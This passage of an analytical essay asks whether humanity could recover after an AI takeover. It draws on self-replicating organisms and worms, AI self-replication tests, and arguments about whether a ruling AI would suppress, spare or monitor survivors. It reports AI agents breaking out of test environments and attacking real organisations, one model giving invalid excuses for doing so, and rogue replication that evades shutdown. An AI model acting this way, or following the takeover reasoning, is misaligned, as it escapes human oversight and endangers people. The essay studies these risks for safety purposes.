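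Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* fit this pattern. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. These are personal judgements, and much of the gap could come from how likely he thinks an AI takeover is, so we cannot use the figures to work out how much harder it would be to recover from one.

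## Do self-copying organisms and programs resist recovery too?

Survivors can learn to avoid a poisoned valley because the poison stays where it is, but rats, bacteria and computer worms can spread back into places that people have cleared. Some also change in ways that defeat whatever people used against them. These self-copying organisms and programs lack the agency and intelligence that worry Carlsmith, but some have still proved impossible to remove.

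We can place these agents between a passive hazard and a planning adversary by asking whether they respond to countermeasures, so that a method that worked last year works less well now. We can also ask whether they prepare for countermeasures that nobody has tried yet.

| Agent | Responds to countermeasures? | Anticipates them? |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive fallout | No | No |
| Invasive animals | Slowly, over generations | No |
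| Bacteria under drug treatment | Often within months | No |
| Computer worm whose makers have lost interest | No | Only as far as its makers did |
| AI agents in 2026 | Yes, within a task | To a limited extent |
| Planning adversary | Yes | Yes |

### Removing the last rat

Whether a population of copies survives depends on a race. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about AI agents that could keep running without their developers, gives the condition for such agents to persist:

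rate of making new copies > rate of takedown

The same condition applies to animals. If an island's rat population doubles every three months, people have to kill more than half the rats every three months to make the population shrink. To eradicate the rats, people have to keep killing at that rate until the last one is dead, and rats usually get harder to find as they become scarce.

People have often eradicated invasive animals anyway. Spatz and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands, of which 88% succeeded. On South Georgia in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped poisoned bait between 2011 and 2015, and by 2018 searchers could find no rats. Glaciers divided the island into areas that rats could not move between, so the team could clear one at a time. By 1989, Britain had eradicated the coypu, a large South American rodent that had escaped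 from fur farms. Success would put the trappers out of work, so the government promised them a bonus for finishing the job. These results are encouraging, but people choose islands where they expect to succeed, and the sea stops the animals from coming back.

Invasive species are much harder to remove from continents. Australia released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, and it now has an estimated 200 million or more. Toads at the edge of their range have evolved longer legs and spread faster than their ancestors did. In the United States, aerial spraying against imported fire ants also killed the native ants that competed with them, and the fire ants returned first. Unlike these two species, some pests adapt to people's efforts to control them. Farmers began using the rat poison warfarin around 1950, and resistant rats appeared in Scotland in 1958.

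### Adapting without foresight

Bacteria can adapt enough to survive a drug without anticipating anything. When doctors began treating tuberculosis with streptomycin in the 1940s, many patients improved and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. A few of the bacteria had been resistant by chance from the start, and the drug killed their competitors.

Doctors solved this problem by giving several drugs at once. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which one in 100 million resists drug A and one in 100 million resists drug B. About ten bacteria will survive drug A alone, enough to restart the infection. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one bacterium in 10 million billion resists both, so the chance that the patient has one is about one in 10 million. Bacteria that could plan would build up resistance to drug B before the doctor prescribed it. Real bacteria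 can develop resistance to one drug at a time only when doctors use the drugs one after the other, or when patients stop taking one of them.

Natural selection can also remove a defence that would have been useful later. Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993 because it no longer worked. Resistant parasites then lost their advantage, and parasites that the drug could kill replaced them. In a trial that began in 2005, chloroquine cured 99% of patients. An adversary with foresight would have kept the defence in case people brought the drug back.

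### Mirror bacteria

A new organism might not need to adapt if existing defences didn't work on it. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala et al., 2024) estimated that doing so was at least a decade away. The 38 scientists who wrote it, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned that nobody should make one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

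Immune systems detect many invaders by the shape of their molecules and then break those molecules down. Both steps might fail against mirror molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in mirror cells, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Much of the food available to mirror bacteria would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, so the scientists thought that the bacteria might grow in the wild and infect a wide range of animals and plants. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the animals and plants at risk.

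If this is right, mirror bacteria could be permanent in the same way as the chytrid fungus, but on a far larger scale. They would obstruct recovery without anticipating anything. The threat is hypothetical, and one of the main uncertainties is how well the bacteria would grow outside a laboratory. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that year against stopping research on mirror molecules, which has medical uses and is still very far from producing a living cell.

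### Drexler's machines and Shulman's seeds

Self-copying machines have caused a similar worry for longer. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves, might outcompete living things. This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler later came to think that such an accident was easy to avoid. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could use tiny machines that were fixed in place and could not work outside the factory. A runaway replicator would be hard to build and have little commercial use, so someone would have to make it on purpose. They considered deliberate misuse the more serious danger.

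An AI might use such machines to survive a war. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, imagines remote facilities that hold copies of an AI and enough equipment to rebuild industry from scratch. The episode's notes call these "seed AIs we can never exterminate". An AI that had them could start a war that destroyed nearly everything else and then regrow. Shulman suggests it might not mind losing most of its copies, because training creates and destroys copies all the time.

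Shulman's own account has more caveats than the notes. A seed would have to be very large with today's technology, because making computer chips requires enormous supply chains, so the AI would first have to develop something much more compact. Until then it would depend on big data centres that people can find. Shulman says an AI attempting a takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest phases. The seeds could make a powerful AI very hard to remove, but they don't explain how it would become powerful.

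### A worm that outlived its makers' interest

Ordinary software has already persisted without anyone in charge of it. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers within a few months. Security companies took over the internet addresses it used to receive instructions. Its makers responded with new versions until spring 2009 and then apparently abandoned it, but the remaining copies kept spreading.

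| Date | Estimated number of infections |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9 million or more |
| Late 2009 | 7 million |
| Late 2011 | 1.7 million |
| 2015 | 400,000 to nearly 1 million |
| 2019 | 500,000 |

These estimates come from different organisations and methods, so the small differences between the later figures mean little. Overall, they fell by about four-fifths in three years, then declined much more slowly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared countries and found that national campaigns to clean up infected computers had no visible effect.

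Conficker's makers at first updated it in response to countermeasures. Once they stopped, the worm could not change, and its numbers fell as people updated or replaced old machines. It also did surprisingly little damage for the number of machines it infected. An abandoned worm is therefore a poor model for an AI that prevents recovery, though it shows how long a program can last when the owners of infected machines have no strong reason to look for it.

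### Programs that could copy themselves and adapt

An AI worm could change without help from its makers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *rogue replication* for AI agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that their population continues after their assigned task ends. Agents could do this without ruling anything or having ambitions.

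The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures some of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests are simplified and run in controlled settings. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* points out that AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

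Other reviews were similarly cautious. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that AI systems had kept running despite attempts to stop them, but only in certain laboratory settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they found had conflicting results. But they considered only systems available up to mid-2025 and warn that such reviews may lag behind the technology.

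In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a more alarming estimate: small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main test, which used a simulated network of eight machines. A fairly large model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Small models managed individual steps but not the whole sequence. The estimate assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate and match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

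Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic itself said that no fully autonomous replicator existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. These points are good reasons to doubt that an outbreak was imminent, but they have less bearing on how hard one would be to end.

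Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to spread slowly, doubling in days, but to be hard to shut down because no central point controls it. If the copies doubled every three days, people would have to remove more than a fifth of them every day to stop the growth. Unlike Conficker, the program might also work out how to use devices it had never encountered. Nolan reports that success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation of copies to as much as 84% in later ones, which could read notes left by earlier copies. Bacteria cannot pass on lessons like this and instead inherit mutations that happened to help.

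The Anthropic researchers recommend making devices more secure but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*). People could govern themselves in such a world, as they do in one with malaria. After a takeover, though, the leftover copies might matter more. People who regained the data centres could lose them again to an AI that had survived on a million forgotten televisions, as the frog fungus survives in healthy carriers.

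### When agents exceeded their limits

AI agents have already gone beyond what people authorised them to do, by breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes these actions from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

- **OpenAI.** In July, agents in a security test got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.
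- **Anthropic.** After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Since reviewers found these cases in old transcripts, apparently nobody had recognised and halted them at the time. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.
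- **AISI.** On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI's case caused no real-world harm, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The worst behaviour came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

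As far as these reports show, the agents were pursuing assigned tasks and had no independent base. The people running the tests still controlled the computers the agents ran on, so stopping them was easy once somebody noticed. But OpenAI took a week to notice, and Anthropic had to search its archives to find out. An agent with copies elsewhere could have used that time to spread.

The agents' technical skills have continued to improve. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test did not involve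 self-copying, but a program that can break into more machines has more places to put copies.

### Losing control with no adversary

Humans could also lose control for good through competition, without a worm or a conspiracy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a quick, open takeover from a gradual loss of control through growing dependence on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of the gradual kind, argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the work and the fighting, the state has less reason to do so.

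Each step may look sensible. A company replaces its managers with AI because its rivals have done so, and a ministry uses AI to keep up with the companies. The companies then use their profits to influence the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them, even if no AI tried to seize power.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks describes the process as evolution. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Suppose AI-run companies produce 1% of an economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while human-run companies produce the rest and grow by 3%. Without anyone planning it, the AI-run companies would account for half of the output in about 70 years.

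One objection is that people do much of the selecting. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves, and developers can drop a model that customers dislike or regulators forbid. Hendrycks expects this influence to shrink as AIs make more of the decisions and change faster than people can follow. He also thinks competition would push developers to accept less safe systems.

Competition can resist countermeasures even though it has no aims. If one country requires human managers, its companies may lose business to countries that don't, and voters may then demand an end to the rule. An agreement that covers everyone avoids this problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although each country had a commercial reason to keep making them. But governments negotiated that treaty while people still controlled both the governments and the factories.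 The longer people waited to negotiate a similar agreement about AI, the less power they might have to enforce it, so the yearly chance of recovery could fall even if nobody was trying to reduce it.

Competition could also produce an adversary that nobody intended. If many AIs compete for computing power and some resist being switched off, those will tend to outlast the others.

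## Would an AI in control have to stop humans from rebuilding?

An AI that could defeat every human attempt at recovery might be indifferent to whether people recover. The argument from a persistent adversary therefore requires the AI to have a motive for stopping them that lasts after it has taken control. The most commonly proposed motive is fear that people would build a rival AI.

### The rival-AI argument

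Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, applies this idea to an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Humans alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. But the next superintelligence they built could cause the first one serious trouble, so Soares expects the first to deal with the problem early. The argument has four steps:

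1. Some people survive the takeover, and they or their descendants could regain industry.
2. People with industry could build a rival AI or threaten the ruling AI in some other way.
3. A dominant AI could prevent this at very little cost.
4. So it has a reason to prevent it, and will do so unless it has a stronger reason not to.

The first step is plausible, since survivors could probably rebuild if nobody stopped them, although it might take thousands of years.

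The second step depends on how far ahead the AI is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. On that view, people would be dangerous only because of what they might build. Kraus objects in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a superintelligence might struggle to defeat billions of other capable AI agents. Kraus is disputing that a takeover would succeed, but if other AIs could cause that much trouble, an AI that did take over would have more reason to fear a new one.

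People would be most dangerous to the AI right after a takeover, while they still had engineers, computer chips and perhaps copies of other AI models. Once they lost that equipment, they would become dangerous again only if industry returned, and by then the AI might have had centuries to grow. If it had factories across the solar system, a rival that started in one valley would be a much smaller threat.

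Even a tiny threat could be worth preventing if prevention is cheap enough. Let q be the chance that people would build a dangerous rival if the AI left them alone, L the share of its resources that the rival would cost it, and c the share it would have to spend on prevention. If the AI simply wants as many resources as possible, and prevention works, it gains by preventing recovery whenever

c < q × L

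If q is one in a million and L is one in a thousand, the expected loss is one billionth of the AI's resources. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With these numbers, prevention would save, on average, more than a thousand times the resources it used.

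To stay in control, an AI would not have to stop people from rebuilding. It would more likely do so as an easy precaution against a small risk. This reasoning assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that wanted to finish some project within ten years would have little reason to worry about what the survivors' descendants might build in five hundred.

### Kill, confine, monitor or ignore

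An AI that wanted to prevent a rival could kill everyone, confine people to a small area, or let them live more freely and monitor them for signs of dangerous technology. It could also ignore them and accept the risk.

| What the AI does | Cost to the AI | Risk to the AI | Population recovery | Technological recovery | Recovery of self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | Possibly high at first, then nothing | Resistance during the attempt, then none from humans | No | No | No |
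| Confines people | Small but continuing | Very low | Only as far as space allows | Only what the AI permits | No |
| Monitors people | Small but continuing | Low if it notices danger in time | Possible | Possible, short of a rival AI | Local matters only |
| Ignores people | Nothing | Low for a long time, then uncertain | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them. A monitoring system would have to detect and shut down every attempt to build a superintelligence, even while clever people worked to subvert it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. A commenter on his essay replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that the police would use little energy compared with the people's own bodies.

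A rough calculation supports the commenter, at least for an AI that has expanded beyond the Earth. A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose that feeding and guarding each person takes ten times as much, or 1,000 watts. Eight billion people would then need 8 trillion watts, about one part in 20,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That much power might matter to an AI confined to this planet, but it would be only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output for an AI that captured all of it.

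Soares and the commenter could both be right about how many resources each option would take. An AI that cared only about resources would choose whichever option used the fewest, even if killing everyone saved only a trillionth of what it had. But an AI that was willing to give up more than a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive would guard them instead. The more powerful the AI, the weaker this preference could be and still lead it to guard people.

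Monitoring would also be easier if the AI only had to look for the industry that a rival needs. Jehn estimated that going from a complex pre-industrial society to modern industry would take about 500 years. If the AI inspected a region every ten years, it would have 50 chances to notice. Even if each inspection had only a 20% chance of success, the chance of missing all 50 would be about 1 in 70,000, assuming the inspections fail independently. If people had found a way of hiding that always worked, such as putting their workshops deep underground, every inspection would fail. Survivors who still had modern chips could also skip most of the 500 years, so the AI would have to watch much more closely at the beginning.

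According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an AI might not bother to attack people in remote places, at least as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation. So it could ignore them for centuries and change its mind later. On the imaginary island, the governor has no reason to send troops into the mountains while the families there keep goats, and he can still send them if the families open a foundry. Until then, the families cannot tell whether he has accepted their independence or postponed the decision.

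### When the AI's industry is the danger

Even if the AI did not care whether survivors rebuilt, the side effects of its industry could also make recovery impossible. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* gives the example of waste heat from data centres, power plants and factories that cover the Earth's surface.

Exponential growth could quickly make waste heat dangerous. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at humanity's level and doubled every year, its waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in a little over nine years. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so this would warm the Earth by about 6 °C. Just over three years later, the waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight and the warming would be nearly 50 °C. Extra water vapour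 in the air would probably make the warming worse. The calculation applies only to energy that would not have heated the Earth anyway, such as energy from nuclear fusion or from solar collectors in space. It also assumes that the AI kept its industry on Earth, which it might not, because the heat would eventually interfere with the machines too.

Soares mentions two other ways that an indifferent AI could kill people. It could surround the Sun with collectors and leave the Earth to freeze, or it could burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. If he is right, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, so an AI that plans to use the Sun for billions of years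 would gain little by burning it.

An AI whose industry ruined the Earth by accident would not be a persistent adversary to the survivors, because it would not be responding to their attempts at recovery. In that respect it would resemble a passive hazard such as fallout, except that it would keep growing instead of fading. The AI would also defend its factories if people tried to shut them down. Recovery could therefore be impossible even if the rival-AI argument is wrong.

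### Would an AI spare people?

Christiano agrees that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but he puts the chance closer to 50% than 99%. He thinks Soares overlooks how little an AI would gain from killing them, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's current income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and other goals they care about only a little, so he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care even less about the civilisation that made it.

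Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters to an AI that wants to settle the universe, because cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. But Greenblatt estimates that the loss would be well under a billionth of what the AI would eventually obtain.

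He thinks an AI might have a small motive to keep people alive because it cares about them slightly, or because somebody else would reward it for doing so. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would pay for humans to survive. The payment could be tiny by the standards of a civilisation that controlled many galaxies.

He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and suffices. After some further adjustments, his estimates are:

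- **Industrial growth:** a 25% chance that it kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.
- **A wish to kill people, or to alter them in ways as bad as death:** an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.
- **The takeover itself:** about 25% of people killed on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, if industrial growth does not cause extinction first.

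Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction if a takeover happens. Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average in takeovers that don't cause extinction, so the overall expected share of deaths from a takeover is about 50%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the numbers mainly illustrate how his reasons combine.

Christiano thinks a small motive to spare people might not be enough if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it, if it never gets round to such a minor goal, or if several AIs are racing one another. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose that two AIs have equally large industries, each of which doubles every ten days. If one pauses for ten days to protect people, the other will have twice as much industry by the time the first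 resumes. The first AI could lose the war as a result, even though a ten-day delay makes almost no difference to the universe as a whole.

Soares doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly. He argues that making it do so, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI with a weak preference for "something about humans" might also replace them with a facsimile it liked better. One reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, with most of that chance coming from possible trade with aliens.

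"Caring slightly" is also ambiguous. Some people give 1% of their income to charity and keep doing so when they become rich. Others would help a stranger only with money they had no use for themselves. An AI of the first kind would spare people once doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. An AI of the second kind might not, because a billionth of the reachable universe could still be several galaxies, and it would have other uses for them. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument requires the AI to resemble the first kind or to have some outside reason to keep people alive. Human behaviour is evidence that such a motive is possible, but much weaker evidence of how often training would produce one.

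### Trading with an AI

People might also survive because they had something to trade. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs could both gain from trade, and that giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts could make peace more attractive than conflict. Even the winner of a war loses something, so two sides can often find a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

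Suppose humans and an AI are disputing resources worth 100. The AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the humans can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 70, and the humans the rest, is better for both than war.

A takeover would destroy most of this bargaining power. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and fighting used up only 0.1 of the 100 units at stake, it could expect 99.8 from a war, so it would never agree to give people more than 0.2. Human courts could also no longer enforce a contract against it. The proposal is therefore much more promising as a way to prevent a takeover than as a way to recover from one.

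People's labour might not help them much. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the automobile was invented. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could turn the material in people's bodies into better trading partners. Many of the remaining horses survive because people enjoy having them around, so he agrees that an AI that felt the same way about humans would let them live.

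Another difficulty with any agreement is that people could promise never to build a rival AI, but their great-grandchildren might break the promise once they were strong enough to benefit. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead a country to attack a growing neighbour before the neighbour becomes dangerous. The AI could avoid this problem by insisting on permanent inspections, but people would then live much as they would if the AI had monitored them without a treaty.

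### Alive, but not in charge

These reasons to spare people are mostly reasons to keep them alive. Greenblatt says that survivors of a takeover would remain disempowered. He adds that an AI with only a very small motive to spare people might not even save the natural world. It could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, because this would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

The reader who doubted that AIs would care gives an example of how an AI could value human lives without valuing human self-rule. In the example, the AI counts each killing as a loss of 1 unit, and a star is worth 1,000 units if the AI uses it but only 10 if humans do. The AI would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, as much as it gains from using 8 million stars. It would give up a great deal to avoid that, even slowing its industrial growth. But it would never hand over a star for people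 to use as they liked, because it would lose 990 units each time. People would get only what they needed to live, and perhaps to be happy.

Other motives would leave people freer. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave people alone simply because they were already there, though perhaps only in a virtual world in "a tiny corner of existence". People there might hold elections and make their own laws. This would be far better than a shelter with a guard at the door, and some people might reasonably consider it enough.

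An arrangement that the AI could withdraw whenever it chose would still fall short of restoring human self-rule. The rival-AI argument applies to kind AIs too, because a new AI might threaten whatever the first one cared about, including people. A ruling AI might therefore permit nearly everything except research that could produce a competitor. Humans already ban some technologies by treaty, but they can amend or leave a treaty. People under the AI could not lift its ban or stop it from later extending the ban to other fields, such as chemistry.

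Soares distinguishes human extinction from a future in which people survive but remain "shackled forever to a low tech level", which he thinks is unlikely. A commenter replied that a powerful AI would not need to restrict people so severely, since it could let them have advanced technology with little loss to itself. If that is right, population and technology could recover completely without humans regaining self-rule.

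### Control first, extinction later

If an AI did decide to kill everyone, Vermeer's team at RAND thought it would find the task difficult. Their 2025 study of nuclear war, pathogens and climate change asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, they concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI could do all of the following:

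- Set extinction as its objective.
- Gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- Persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- Keep operating without human support.

Present systems apparently fall well short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they cannot cause humanity to lose control. But that judgement dates from February 2026, before that summer's incidents. Vermeer also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

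Vermeer also writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This seems to contradict Soares and Greenblatt, who think an AI could cause extinction as a side effect of industry, but the two views mainly concern different stages of a takeover. The team imagined an AI that had to hide from people who could still stop it, and such an AI could hardly fill the planet with factories unnoticed. An AI already in control would not need to hide, and it could cause extinction without aiming to.

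The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, made a similar objection to the study. Those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist, that the rest give up. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace it chose. Killing all humans directly is therefore much harder than taking over, so evidence that it would be difficult gives little reassurance about a takeover.

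An AI that remained in control would have the time and opportunity to take the follow-up actions that Vermeer thinks extinction would require. Isolated communities could hide from one attack, but they might not be able to hide for a thousand years. The AI would not necessarily want to kill them, though, because it would have less reason to attack people who could no longer threaten it.

The Observatory illustrates its point with the Netherlands in May 1940. The country surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, only about 0.01% of its nine million inhabitants. The comparison makes conquest look easier than it was, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb Utrecht as well. The Dutch also surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to give up, so an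 AI with that intention would do well to hide it.

The Dutch lost control of their country for only five years. The queen and her government had escaped to London, and resistance groups operated inside the country. Allied armies freed most of the south in the autumn of 1944, and the German forces in the rest of the country surrendered the following May. The Dutch could hardly have driven out the occupiers alone. They regained self-rule largely because Germany had never conquered Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States. A complete AI takeover would leave no such allies.

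## Could an AI's control last indefinitely?

An AI that ruled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear, so it would stay in power until something in its own system failed. Human governments often fail from within, because rulers die, soldiers change sides and heirs want something different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these weaknesses. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

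### The case for a very long rule

The argument has three steps:

1. A digital system can store a detailed set of goals without losing any information.
2. AGIs can run an institution that keeps pursuing those goals faithfully.
3. If the institution starts out with military and economic dominance, it can defend itself against everyone else.

Writing already preserves goals to some extent, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. A stored AGI could answer questions about new situations, and an institution could start up the same AGI ten thousand years later and ask again. If AGIs also did all the essential work, the institution would not depend on people who might desert it.

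An AGI would not age either, though this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

To stay dominant, the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. Watching everyone all the time would be more than enough. In 2022, eight AI chips, which together probably did at least as much computing as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, one artificial guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. But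 the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At those rates, the cost would drop to 1% of 2022 output within about 11 to 37 years.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long even if it stopped all growth and change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

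These claims are about what is possible, not what is likely. They assume that somebody has learned how to give an AGI the intended goals, which might take a while after the first AGI appears. *AGI and Lock-in* also explicitly leaves open whether a stable institution would be possible after an AI takeover, so applying its claims to a misaligned AI requires a further argument.

A misaligned AI would exist because people had failed to control the goals of something they built. If it built a more capable successor, it might likewise fail to control the successor's goals. But it could avoid the problem for a time by copying itself. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that a dominant institution faces an easier version of the problem than AI companies do, because it does not have to keep up with competitors and can use slow and expensive methods to check its systems. An AI that had already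 taken over would have the same advantage.

### Five copies and one shared mistake

Computers can correct errors by keeping several copies of data and going with the majority. Suppose that each of five copies of a stored digit has an independent 1% chance of changing before the next check. The majority will be wrong only if at least three copies change, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. With nine copies, the chance is about 1 in 80 million. More efficient codes can achieve very low error rates with much less extra storage.

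Earthquakes and fires can destroy an entire copy, so the AI would also keep copies in different places. Suppose it has five, each with a 1% chance of destruction per century, and it replaces any lost copy at the end of the century. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same century is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

If the AI keeps replacing lost copies, the total chance of losing all five over 100 million years is about 1 in 10,000. If it never replaced a copy, it would have a 97% chance of losing all five within 50,000 years. Its survival therefore depends on continuing to work and to make computers.

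The calculation also fails if one event can destroy every copy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of such an event each century:

| Number of copies | Chance of total loss over a million centuries, with independent accidents only | Chance with a shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 trillion | 63% |

Once the AI has five copies, adding more makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

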